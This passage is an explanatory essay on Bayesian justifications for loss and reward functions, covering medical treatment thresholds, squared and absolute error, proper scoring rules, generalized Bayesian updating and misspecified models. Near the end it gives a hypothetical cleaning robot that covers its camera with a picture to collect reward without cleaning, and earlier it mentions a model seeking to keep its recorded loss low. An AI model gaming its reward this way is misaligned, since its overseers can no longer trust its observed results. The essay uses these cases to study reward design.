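# Bayesian justifications for loss and reward functions, and where they fail

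## What it means to justify a loss on Bayesian grounds

A loss function assigns a number to an output or an action, with lower numbers being better. Statisticians use loss functions to choose estimates, and machine-learning researchers use them to train models. A reward function is a loss function with the sign reversed. It is the usual form in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives scores and adjusts its behaviour to raise them. Utility, by contrast, is how good an outcome is by the standard the designer cares about, whether or not anyone can observe it. For example, a teacher can use the number of spelling mistakes in an essay as a loss, but the essay's utility is its worth to its readers, which she may never learn.

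People often choose a loss out of convenience or habit. Justifying one on Bayesian grounds means starting from a probability model of the situation, working out what someone who reasoned correctly from that model would do, and showing that minimising the loss leads to the same action or close to it. The full calculation is usually infeasible because it requires weighing every hypothesis about the world against all the evidence. In those cases, the loss is a heuristic that stands in for the full calculation and takes less computation.

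### Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss

Bayesian reasoning begins with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats these probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences. The prior is the set of probabilities a person gives the hypotheses before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the set she gives them afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior. An older version of the entry states the principle behind this, conditionalisation, with the proviso that the evidence must be everything the person has learnt and that she must have given it a probability above zero beforehand.

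To get from beliefs to a decision one needs a loss as well. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), which deals with whether to launch a new policy or roll it back, lists what goes in: the available actions, the information about their effects, and a loss for each action given those effects. If the effects were known, one would simply take the action with the smaller loss. Since they rarely are, one averages:

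expected loss of action a = sum over states w of P(w | data) × L(a, w)

The Bayesian rule is to take the action for which this sum is lowest.

*How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates such a decision with a physician who sees a patient with a sore throat. Antibiotics help if the cause is a streptococcal infection. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one in five such patients is infected. Leaving an infected patient untreated has a loss of 10, treating any patient has a loss of 1, and leaving an uninfected patient untreated has a loss of 0. A quick test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. After a positive result, the probability of infection is 0.2 × 0.8 divided by (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 67%. After a negative result, it is about 5%.

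| Evidence | Probability of infection | Expected loss, treating | Expected loss, not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Positive test | 67% | 1 | 6.7 |
| Negative test | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |

The physician should treat unless the test is negative. This follows from a classic result of Pauker and Kassirer, which is the starting point for *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). If B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not, then treating and not treating have equal expected utility when the probability of illness is 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is 9 and H is 1, so the physician should treat whenever the probability of infection is above 10%. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for manufacturing, where a process is approved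 only if the posterior probability that it falls short of the requirement is no greater than the cost of a false rejection divided by the sum of the two error costs.

Beliefs and losses enter this calculation separately. Suppose the patient reacts badly to antibiotics, so that treatment has a loss of 4. The threshold rises to 40% and the physician should no longer treat without a test, but the probabilities in the table do not change. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) counts this as a considerable advantage of the Bayesian approach, since the same posterior can be used even when somebody picks the loss after seeing the data.

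A Bayesian justification for a loss still needs a source for its utilities and probabilities. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* measures benefit and harm in quality-adjusted life years and converts them into money at the rate the decision maker would pay for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism leaves open whether the probabilities are someone's actual degrees of belief, the degrees that the evidence warrants, or objective chances. So anyone who defends a loss by appealing to "the" posterior has to say whose prior it started from.

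Even this small formula assumes that the utilities stay the same whatever the probability of disease, and that assumption can fail. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe patients who have had one blood clot and may have another. If the physician defines the disease as the next clot, which is also the harm that treatment should prevent, she counts the clot in both the probability and the utility. The original derivation is correct, but it does not cover this case. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the underlying predisposition as certain and ask how high the risk of another clot must be before treatment is worthwhile. That threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots that treatment prevents. With a harm of 2% and a drug that prevents 80% of recurrences (again invented figures), the threshold is 2.5%. It rises to 5% for a patient who minds a serious bleed twice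 as much as a clot.

### Three things called "the loss"

In the sore-throat example, the loss was a bad consequence for the patient. The word had this sense when it entered statistics. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, traces it to a 1939 paper by Abraham Wald, who was thinking of industrial production and treated the loss from an error as a sum of money. In machine learning, the word more often means a number that a computer calculates during training. Stanford HAI's *What is a Loss Function?* defines it as a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are compared with the correct values, and the training procedure uses that measure to adjust the model. Campolo also describes the shared error rates that researchers use to rank finished models. People call these losses too, although a benchmark score need not match either the number used in training or the actual consequences for anyone.

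Even in the physician's case, the physician's loss, the training loss and the standard used to judge the program can differ. Suppose a hospital trains a program to label patients as infected or healthy with as few mistakes as possible, and treats those labelled infected. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) notes that when a loss penalises all errors equally, the best rule is to choose the most probable hypothesis. The program will therefore label patients infected only when the probability of infection is above 50%, although under the physician's loss treatment is worthwhile from 10%. Every patient in between goes without antibiotics that would have been worth giving. Judging programs by their accuracy adds to the problem, because it can favour a program with a higher average loss. If one patient in five is infected, a program that labels everybody healthy is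 right about 80% of patients and has an average loss of 2, while one that labels everybody infected is right about only 20% but has an average loss of 1.

A simple fix in this case is to count each infected patient nine times in training, which moves the program's threshold to 10%. A reply to John Langford's blog post *Question* describes this method for a case with costs of one and two dollars. The post itself is about when to take the loss into account. Langford writes that the standard Bayesian approach is to predict the probability of each possibility and only then choose whatever minimises the expected loss. Many practitioners skip the probabilities and train directly on their loss or a close proxy for it. Langford prefers the direct approach based on experience, but he calls the answer unclear. One reader objects that the Bayesian approach adapts more easily if the losses change later.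 *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* offers some theoretical support for the direct approach. The best decision depends only on the posterior, so there is arguably no need to learn the prior and the likelihood separately.

To justify a training loss on Bayesian grounds is to claim that minimizing it directly gives the same result as following the Bayesian recipe. The training loss is a heuristic for the cost when, under explicit assumptions, lowering the loss tends to lower the cost. This link may hold in only one direction. Take log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. With two possible answers and logarithms in base 2, a model that picks the wrong answer gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so each mistake adds at least 1 to the total. The average log loss is therefore never below the error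 rate, so a low log loss guarantees a low error rate. But a low error rate doesn't guarantee a low log loss, as another of Langford's readers points out. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 51% makes no mistakes, yet its average log loss is 0.97. Someone who compared models by log loss alone might reject it, even though it classifies perfectly.

Most losses that designers use are behavioural losses, which depend only on outputs, actions and their observable results, and not on how the system arrived at them. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviourist". A program that recognises the infection gets the same score as one that has memorised the patient list if both give the same labels.

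Some alignment researchers object to saying that a loss "represents" a goal or is "aligned with" it. Suppose an engineer says her loss is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. She might mean that the computer can only register a low number if the system has written a good novel. She might mean that, in some mathematical idealisation of the task, the lowest loss belongs to text that people would rightly consider a good novel. Or she might be predicting that training with this loss will produce a model that writes good novels when asked. Each claim needs different evidence. Saying "the system wants to minimise its loss" is also imprecise, because a system that tried to keep a number in a computer's memory low would behave quite differently from one that tried to make accurate predictions. These researchers want designers to say what the system should learn and why training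 on this loss should teach it.

Others in the field think this goes too far. They reply that it is still useful to ask whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss, because training tends to correct behaviour that does. This reply is fair, and it fits the narrower claim of a Bayesian justification, which relates a training loss to a cost under a model and need not involve what the system wants.

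### Where the objective comes from

Minimizing expected loss takes the loss function as given, which leaves open what justifies that function. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) sees a regress here. Any principle for choosing among objective functions looks like a higher-order objective function, so the search for a single ultimate objective starts again.

Gershman's solution is a "subjective function", an objective whose definition refers to the agent itself. The usual reward is stipulated without reference to any feature of the agent, so it applies to every agent alike. His example of a subjective function is expected prediction error, the amount by which things will go better than the agent estimated. If the agent's estimate stays fixed during the calculation, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum of prediction errors reduces to the true value of the agent's course of action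 minus its own estimate of that value. In a maze whose exit is worth 0.9, an agent that expected 0.4 scores 0.5 for heading there, while one that already expected 0.9 scores 0 and has reason to look for another goal. The two agents may walk the same path and still score differently, so the subjective function is not a behavioural loss.

The proposal has some evidence behind it as an account of where people's goals come from. Gershman cites an experiment in which most young children told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, while children invited to make a game of it tended to jump for the high ones. The proposal is weaker as an answer to the regress, because someone still has to say why expected prediction error is worth maximising. Children seem to pursue it, but that does not make the resulting goals good. Gershman also says that the idea is not fully worked out as a practical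 algorithm. He reports that researchers who let a system learn its own loss usually tie the process to an outside measure of performance, because otherwise the system could give every output the highest reward.

A Bayesian justification also needs an outside standard, which is the designer's utility. The physician can use Bayes' theorem to work out how likely an infection is, but not how bad an untreated one would be.

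### Ordinary situations

Each derivation of a loss needs assumptions of its own, but a few conditions recur. A situation is ordinary, or mundane, when they hold well enough:

- The hypotheses include something close to the truth (statisticians call this realisability), so the patient does not have some third illness that the physician never considered.
- Observations bear on what matters as they did when the designer derived the loss, and a positive test means what it meant in the trials.
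- The situation resembles those the designer considered, which it might not if a program built for sore throats in adults began to see infants.
- The thing predicted does not depend on the report, just as the bacteria in a patient's throat are there or not whatever the physician writes down.
- There is one agent with one history and a reliable memory, so that "the evidence so far" picks out one definite body of evidence.

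These are matters of degree, and the error caused by a small departure will vary between losses. Practitioners have long been wary of at least the realisability assumption. One reply to Langford's post says that Bayesian methods are optimal only under very strong assumptions about the model and the prior, and that methods which model how the data arise are known to run into trouble when the model is badly wrong.

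Even if all five conditions hold, they don't establish whether a low loss settles what a system has learnt. The forum post *the loss function doesn’t capture what you really want* discusses a function that classifies every small greyscale image the way people want. That is enough for sorting images. The post adds that the function is a different kind of thing from people's desires about classification, and that with a flexible enough architecture, some models that fit the data are unsafe. For example, a model that searched for plans to keep its recorded loss low would be dangerous, though the post considers it unrealistic to assume that training would produce one.

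## Deriving a loss for predictions

The physician with the sore-throat patients could say how bad each mistake would be. Someone who trains a program to predict waiting times or the weather often can't, and usually derives the loss from a probability model of the data instead. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge recommend this as a principled way to choose a sensible loss function.

### From a probability model to a loss

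The designer first writes down the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. She multiplies these to get the likelihood of the whole data set, which is correct only if the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Finally, she takes minus the logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and, as FAU's *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning* point out, leaves the position of the maximum unchanged. The minus sign turns maximization into minimization. The result is a loss with one term per observation, from which she can drop any terms that are the same for every hypothesis.

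Suppose a clerk records how long five people waited at a bus stop: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 minutes. She wants a single number θ for the usual wait, and she models each recorded wait as θ plus a random error. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, a wait of y minutes has the probability density

p(y | θ) = exp(−(y − θ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

and minus its logarithm is

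(y − θ)² / 2σ² + log(σ√(2π))

The second term does not depend on θ. If σ is the same for every wait, dividing by 2σ² only rescales the first term, so the clerk can use the squared error, (y − θ)². A course page from EPFL also states that the variance must be constant. If the clerk had timed some people with a stopwatch and guessed the rest, the derived loss would divide each squared error by the variance of that measurement, and the guesses would count for less.

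Notes from Princeton University treat the choice of a noise model as a parallel to the choice of a loss. Another common noise model is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian:

p(y | θ) = exp(−|y − θ| / b) / 2b

Here b is the average size of an error. The negative log density is |y − θ| / b plus a constant, so this model gives the absolute error as the loss.

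The mean of the five waits, 6, minimises the total squared error, while the median, 3, minimises the total absolute error.

| Estimate of the usual wait | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 295 | 21 |
| 6 minutes | 250 | 28 |

The 20-minute wait accounts for the difference. Moving the estimate from 3 to 6 raises the squared error on the four short waits from 6 to 54 but cuts the squared error on the long one from 289 to 196. The same move adds 10 to the absolute error on the short waits and removes only 3 from the absolute error on the long one. If the long wait had been 200 minutes, the mean would be 42 and the median would still be 3.

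The Bayesian choice between these losses therefore depends on how likely we think outliers are. Under a Gaussian distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the probability is about 1 in 1,200. A clerk who knows that buses sometimes break down expects occasional large errors, and so has a reason to prefer absolute error.

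A second justification for squared error does not assume Gaussian noise. If y has mean m, the expected squared error of a prediction a is the variance of y plus (m − a)². *Loss functions for approximation* (Lemm, 2001) uses this decomposition to show that the mean is the best prediction under squared error whatever the shape of the distribution, and also shows that the median is best under absolute error. So if the clerk's actual loss grows with the square of her error, she should report a mean even if she believes the noise is Laplace. She would use the Laplace likelihood to update her beliefs and the squared loss only to choose what to report. Anyone who defends squared error should say which justification she relies on, because the Gaussian one requires evidence about the noise and this one requires evidence about the losses that errors cause.

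### Categories and weight penalties

Many programs predict a category instead of a number. If a model gives probability f_k to category k, then f_k is the likelihood of one observation in that category, and minus its logarithm is the log loss. The average over a data set in which category k has frequency r_k is the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(sum over k of r_k × log f_k)

Suppose that of ten days, five were sunny, three were cloudy and two were wet. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% for every day has a cross-entropy of 1.03, the lowest possible value. A forecast that gives all three equal probability has a cross-entropy of 1.10. The difference of 0.07 is the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the equal forecast, and Lemm shows that minimising expected log loss always amounts to minimising a KL divergence of this kind. In *Negative log-likelihood*,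 Raschka follows the same steps for two categories and derives what programmers call the logistic loss.

Cross-entropy rests on weaker assumptions than squared error. Deriving squared error requires the errors to follow a Gaussian, which has one particular shape, whereas a distribution over categories can match any set of frequencies. The derivation of cross-entropy still needs a fixed list of categories and independent observations. Realisability can fail here too, because a model that calculates its probabilities from air pressure and temperature may be unable to produce the right ones for every combination of readings.

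None of these losses includes a prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so minus the logarithm of the posterior is the loss derived above plus minus the logarithm of the prior, up to a constant. The extra term is a penalty on the hypothesis itself. Suppose a model has weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the designer's prior for each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation τ. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the loss becomes

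total squared error + (σ² / τ²) × (sum of squared weights)

A designer who strongly expects small weights chooses a small τ, which makes the penalty heavy. A Laplace prior instead penalizes the absolute values of the weights, as in lasso regression. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, write the prior's contribution as a loss that is zero for the hypothesis with the highest prior density and rises as the density falls.

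In the bus-stop example, θ is the only weight. If the clerk's prior is centred on zero and has the same standard deviation as the noise, she minimises the total squared error plus θ². Her estimate is 30 / (5 + 1) = 5 minutes, a little below the mean of 6. With 500 waits and the same mean, the estimate would be 3,000 / 501, or about 5.99, because the penalty stays the same size while the total squared error grows.

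Minimising a penalised loss finds only the most probable hypothesis, while the full Bayesian calculation averages over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probability. Suppose five patients have taken a new drug, none reacted badly, and before the trial every reaction rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely. The most probable rate is now 0%, but averaging over the posterior gives the next patient a 1 in 7 chance of reacting. If a program forecasts 0% and that patient reacts, its log loss is infinite. The two figures get closer as the data accumulate, and after 500 patients without a reaction they are 0% and 0.2%. Relying on the most probable hypothesis is therefore most dangerous when there are few observations and the rare outcome is harmful.

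### Losses that reward honest forecasts

If the output is a probability, another way to check a loss is to ask whether a forecaster could do better by misreporting her belief. A scoring rule is a loss that scores each forecast against the outcome and averages the results. It is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected loss by reporting her actual belief.

Suppose she believes that it will rain with probability p, and she reports q. Her expected log loss is

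−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss falls until q reaches p and rises after that. If p is 0 or 1, one of the two terms disappears and the other is lowest at q = p. Log loss is therefore proper.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

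p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when she reports q = p, so the Brier score is also proper.

Absolute error fails this test, although it worked well for waiting times. The expected absolute error of a reported probability q is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent example. Six of ten players in an experiment defect and four cooperate. A model that predicts defection with certainty has an error rate of 0.4, while a model that reports the exact frequencies has an error rate of 0.48. This happens because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 is usually 0 or 1.

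There are many proper scoring rules, and d'Eon and colleagues cite Gneiting and Raftery's theorem that every one of them comes from a strictly convex function, a curve that always bends upwards. For a yes/no event, the curve runs over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If the forecaster reports q, the expected loss is minus the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the tangent drawn at p is the highest at p, and the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting p. The curve q² − q gives the Brier score, and q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) gives log loss.

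These two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If it rains after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.01%, the Brier score is still just under 1, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. Under log loss, a single overconfident forecast can therefore lose a contest. D'Eon and colleagues report that one set of axioms singles out log loss and another singles out the Brier score, so adding axioms does not settle which rule is better.

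Properness is a limited guarantee. A forecaster with poor beliefs will still do badly under a proper rule. The proofs above also treat p as fixed, but p might change if people act on the forecast.

### Comparing models that cannot be exactly right

A loss is proper if the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. This requirement does little to determine how the loss ranks two wrong distributions, which matters in fields where every model is wrong. d'Eon and colleagues write about one such field, behavioural game theory, where researchers model how people play strategic games. These models have only a few parameters, so that researchers can interpret them, and they can rarely reproduce the true frequencies of play.

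The textbook advice is to compare such models by likelihood. This follows from the likelihood principle, which says that if one of the candidate distributions produced the data, the likelihood contains all the information in the data about which one it was. d'Eon and colleagues object to the assumption that one of the candidates produced the data. Without it, the argument does not show that the candidate with the highest likelihood is the best description.

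They propose five axioms instead. Four of them say what should happen to the loss when either the prediction or the data change, and three of those use the idea of a Pareto improvement. One distribution is a Pareto improvement on another if its probability for every action is at least as close to the target, without overshooting, and is strictly closer for at least one action. The axioms are:

- On any given data set, a Pareto improvement towards the observed frequencies must lower the loss.
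- A Pareto improvement towards the true distribution must lower the expected loss on new data.
- Only the observed frequencies may matter, so the order and number of observations must not affect the loss.
- If the prediction stays the same and the frequencies in a second data set of equal size are a Pareto improvement towards it, the loss on the second data set must be lower.
- A prediction that matches the observed frequencies exactly must have a loss of zero.

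Most of the usual losses break at least one of these. The total log loss doubles when an experimenter repeats the study with twice as many people and gets the same frequencies. KL divergence is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to an action that someone took. In one example, 100 people choose among three actions and the counts are 1, 19 and 80. KL divergence is infinite both for a model that predicts 0%, 20% and 80%, which is nearly right, and for one that predicts 0%, 100% and 0%, which is badly wrong. This is a practical problem for classical economic models, which often predict that nobody will take certain actions.

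Proper scoring rules also fail, because a worse prediction can get a lower (better) score when the observed frequencies differ. Suppose a model predicts 60% defection. If six out of ten players defect, the prediction is exactly right and its Brier score is 0.24. If nine out of ten defect, the prediction is worse, but the score falls to 0.18. (d'Eon and colleagues add up the squared errors for both actions, which doubles these figures.) This happens because the average Brier score, from the formula in the previous section, is (q − r)² + r(1 − r), where q is the prediction and r is the observed frequency. The second term is smaller when nearly everyone does the same thing.

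Removing that second term solves the problem. What remains is the squared distance between the predicted and observed frequencies, and it is the only loss in common use that satisfies all five axioms. It belongs to a larger family that d'Eon and colleagues call diagonal bounded Bregman divergences. To build one, choose a convex function b whose slope stays finite between 0 and 1, and add up over all actions

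b(r) − b(f) − b′(f) × (r − f)

where r is the observed frequency of an action, f is its predicted probability and b′ is the slope of b. Each term is the gap between the curve at r and the tangent drawn at f. Choosing b(x) = x² gives (r − f)². Choosing x log x would give KL divergence, but its slope is infinite at zero, which is what caused the trouble with the three actions.

This objection applies more to reporting results than to training. The term r(1 − r) does not depend on the prediction, so the Brier score and the squared distance always rank two models the same way on the same data. d'Eon and colleagues accept that scoring rules are often a good choice for training, since a computer can process the data one observation at a time. They also say that their first two axioms are unnecessary for large neural networks, where properness is enough. Of the five axioms, they consider requiring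 a zero minimum the most subjective.

The argument is persuasive within its limits, but it replaces the Bayesian derivation with judgements about what makes one description better than another. Those judgements are deliberately weak. In most pairs of wrong models, neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because each is closer to the truth on some actions. Two losses from the recommended family can rank such a pair differently, so someone who needs a single ranking still has to say which errors matter more.

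### Updating beliefs with a loss in place of a likelihood

Sometimes a researcher has no probability model that she trusts but still wants to report how uncertain she is. The clerk may want to know the median wait at her bus stop without claiming to know how delays arise. Bissiri and colleagues offer a way to do this. The researcher picks a loss whose expected value is lowest at the quantity she wants, such as absolute error for a median, and updates her prior by the rule

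posterior(θ) is proportional to prior(θ) × exp(−w × total loss of θ)

Statisticians call the positive constant w the learning rate. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and w is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' theorem.

The exponential form follows mainly from a coherence requirement: updating on one observation and then on another must give the same posterior as updating once on the sum of their losses. Dividing each prior probability by one plus the loss, for example, fails this requirement. Suppose the clerk thinks that the median is either 3 or 6 and gives both the same prior probability. If she processes all five waits together, the odds in favour of 3 are 29 to 22, or about 1.3 to 1. If she processes the same waits one at a time, the odds are 25 to 1.

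The proof also assumes that adding the same number to the loss of every hypothesis changes nothing, so only the difference in loss between two hypotheses matters. Ruling out some hypotheses before the update must also give the same result as ruling them out afterwards. Bissiri and colleagues apply these conditions to three hypotheses and find that the update must multiply the prior odds of any two by a factor g(d), which depends on the difference d between their losses and not on the prior. Two updates in a row, with loss differences d and e, multiply the odds by g(d) × g(e), and coherence requires this to equal g(d + e). Since a higher loss must also mean a lower probability, g must have the form g(d) = exp(−w × d), where w is a positive constant.

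They also derive the same formula by choosing the posterior that minimises the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. This posterior moves away from the prior only as far as the improved fit to the data justifies.

Bissiri and colleagues insist that the result is not an approximation to ordinary Bayes or to anything else. The median of the waits is a definite fact about the population, and on their account the update expresses coherent beliefs about it. One of their applications, a search for genetic markers that affect survival among 918 patients with colon cancer, shows the method's appeal. A full Bayesian analysis would need a model of how the risk of death changes over time, which is not what they want to learn. Their loss depends only on the order in which the patients died, so they can leave that model out.

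### How the learning rate sets the confidence

The proof does not fix the learning rate, w. In the clerk's case, the total absolute errors are 21 for a median of 3 and 28 for a median of 6, so the odds in favour of 3 are exp(7w) to 1. These are about 1,097 to 1 with a learning rate of 1, but about 2 to 1 with a rate of 0.1. Only the first result is strong support for 3, although both use the same five waits, prior and loss. Coherence does not help to choose between the rates, because at any rate, updating in stages gives the same odds as updating on all five waits together. At a rate of 1, for example, the four short waits give odds of about 22,026 to 1, and the long wait then cuts these to about 1,097 to 1.

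Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set the constant w. A researcher can treat her prior as worth a certain number of observations and weight the data to match. She can choose w so that her posterior intervals agree with conventional confidence intervals, or treat w as unknown and give it a prior. Another method sets the expected loss from one observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. With squared error and a Gaussian prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same weight as in the Gaussian likelihood. This method requires the researcher to know or estimate σ, so it still relies on part of the probability model.

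Their analysis of American elections suggests how much the learning rate can depend on how the calibration is set up. It groups similar states and periods using the Republican shares of the presidential vote in 16 southern states from 1900 to 1968. One reasonable setting of the calibration gives a learning rate of 0.0036, and another gives 0.0012. Bissiri and colleagues describe the rate as quite stable and use the lower figure. But dividing the rate by three takes the cube root of the odds that the data give for one grouping over another, so odds of 1,000 to 1 at the higher rate would become 10 to 1 at the lower.

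### Beliefs and randomised decisions

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) argue in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss-based update does not generally produce a belief. They distinguish a belief posterior, which is what someone should believe after conditioning a joint probability model on the data, from a decision posterior, which is a set of weights for choosing an action at random. Their main theorem is that a loss-based update is a belief posterior only if the loss is minus a log-likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that depends only on the data.

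They also give a test for whether a loss corresponds to a likelihood. For each hypothesis, a designer adds up exp(−w × loss) over every possible observation. If the total is finite and the same for every hypothesis, dividing exp(−w × loss) by it gives a likelihood. If the total varies between hypotheses, no likelihood will produce the same update as the loss.

The clerk's absolute error passes this test because the total is 2/w whatever the median is. The implied likelihood is a Laplace distribution with an average error of 1/w, so her update is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and the learning rate w describes the noise. A rate of 1 means that waits differ from the median by 1 minute on average, and a rate of 0.1 means that they differ by 10. The recorded waits differ from 3 minutes by an average of 4.2. Setting the average error to 4.2 gives a learning rate of about 0.24 and odds of about 5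 to 1, which is much more believable than 1,097 to 1. Five observations are too few to estimate the noise well, but they are enough to show that a rate of 1 was far too high.

McAlinn and Takanashi give an example that fails. Suppose a researcher wants to learn the spread σ of measurements y centred on zero, and uses the loss y²/2σ². This resembles the Gaussian log-likelihood but leaves out the term log σ. Without that term, a larger σ always gives a lower loss, however tightly the measurements cluster. The loss fails the test because the total is proportional to σ.

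If an update fails the test, the weights need another justification. Someone who only minimises expected loss has no reason to randomise. If the clerk had to act on one of her two estimates, choosing 3 would give a total loss of 21, while choosing at random with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of 3 would give an expected total of 23.3. Randomising makes sense only if there is a penalty for moving away from a starting distribution. McAlinn and Takanashi set this penalty equal to the KL divergence from the starting distribution, divided by the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1 and an even split as the starting distribution, the expected loss plus penalty is 27.9 for always choosing 3, 24.5 for keeping the even split, and 23.9 for the 2-to-1 mixture, which is the lowest possible. They derive the KL divergence from a requirement that unrelated decisions should not affect each other, and they warn that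 this requirement may be unreasonable for networks or time series, where the parts of a problem interact. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula to update a policy, with a reward in place of minus the loss.

The distinction matters when comparing models. Bayesians often compare two models by the probability each assigned to the data as a whole. A loss-based update has a corresponding number, but adding a constant to the loss changes that number without changing the posterior. Two researchers with identical posteriors could therefore favor different models. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict new observations under a proper scoring rule.

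The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove and is hard to dispute, but its implications for belief are less settled. As Bissiri and colleagues can argue, a median or other minimiser of expected loss is a real quantity, and a person may have beliefs about it without a model of everything else. But this does not show that any particular number is the right degree of belief. Until something outside the update fixes the learning rate w, a posterior probability of 99.9% depends as much on the choice of w as on the waits.

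### What the posterior converges to when every hypothesis is false

The derivations from noise models assumed that one of the hypotheses was true. If none is, more data will not correct the mistake. Bissiri and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, the posterior instead concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This happens because the average log loss of each hypothesis approaches its expected value under the true distribution as observations accumulate, and the hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss is also the one with the smallest KL divergence. With another loss, the posterior concentrates on whatever minimises the expected value of that loss.

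Suppose waits close to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 minutes are equally common at the clerk's bus stop, and she keeps updating a Gaussian model as she collects data. Her posterior for θ will settle on the mean, 6 minutes. If she sets the standard deviation of the noise to the 7 minutes that the data suggest, the posterior's standard deviation after 500 waits is only about 20 seconds. She would be right to be this sure about the mean, but hardly anyone waits 6 minutes, and her model gives a probability of about 20% to a wait of less than zero. With a Laplace model, she would become equally sure of a figure near 3 minutes. Both posteriors are narrow even though both models are wrong, so she can't detect the error from their width.

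It is also unclear what the posterior probabilities mean in such a case. They cannot be probabilities that a hypothesis is true, since the clerk may know that every hypothesis is false. Bissiri and colleagues reinterpret them as beliefs about which hypothesis is closest to the truth in KL divergence. This gives the calculation a meaning even when the model is wrong, provided KL divergence measures the kind of closeness the designer cares about.

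A program with a higher posterior probability can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose the true probability of infection for a group of patients is 12%, and a physician has to choose between a program that always predicts 9% and one that always predicts 30%. The first has a much smaller KL divergence from the truth (0.005 against 0.091) and a better expected Brier score, and with enough data its posterior probability will approach one. But suppose treatment has a loss of 1 and an untreated infection has a loss of 10, so the physician treats patients whose probability of infection is above 10%. If she used the first program, she would leave these patients untreated, with an expected loss of 1.2 each, whereas with the second she would treat them all, with a loss of 1 each.

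## Rewarding what can be observed in place of what matters

The clerk at the bus stop could score her estimates because she saw how long people waited. Often nobody sees the outcome that matters. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean room, so her utility is 1 if the room is clean and 0 otherwise. She only ever receives a camera reading, so she needs a reward she can calculate from it.

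The most direct Bayesian answer is to pay the robot the expected utility given everything on record. Write h for the history, meaning the robot's actions and observations so far, and s for the hidden state of the room. The reward is

R(h) = sum over s of P(s | h) × U(s)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the history. If a robot follows policy π, its expected reward is

sum over h of P(h | π) × R(h) = sum over h and s of P(h, s | π) × U(s)

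and the right-hand side is the policy's expected utility. This is the law of total expectation: averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average. The replacement leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so the best policy for the observable reward is also the best policy for the hidden utility.

One reward function works for every policy because the history includes the actions. A policy affects the probability of a history only through the actions it selects, and it selects them without access to the hidden state s. It therefore contributes the same factor to that probability for every s, and the factor cancels when Bayes' theorem normalizes the probabilities.

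### A robot that covers its camera

In an invented example, a room is clean with probability 0.5, and a camera reads "clean" 90% of the time when the room is clean and 20% of the time when it isn't. The camera therefore reads "clean" 55% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2). The probability that the room is clean is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, when the camera reads "clean", and 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11, when it doesn't. The owner can use these two probabilities as the robot's rewards for the two readings. An honest robot's average reward is then 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 ≈ 0.5, which is the true expected utility.

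Suppose the robot can tape a picture of a clean room over the lens. The camera then always reads "clean", and the table gives a reward of 0.82 every time, although the room is no cleaner. A posterior that also conditions on the covering gives 0.5, because a covered camera reads "clean" whatever the state of the room, so the reading carries no information. The robot could instead clean the room, which we assume raises the probability that it is clean to 0.9.

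| What the robot does | Probability that the room is clean | Average pay, fixed table | Average pay, full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
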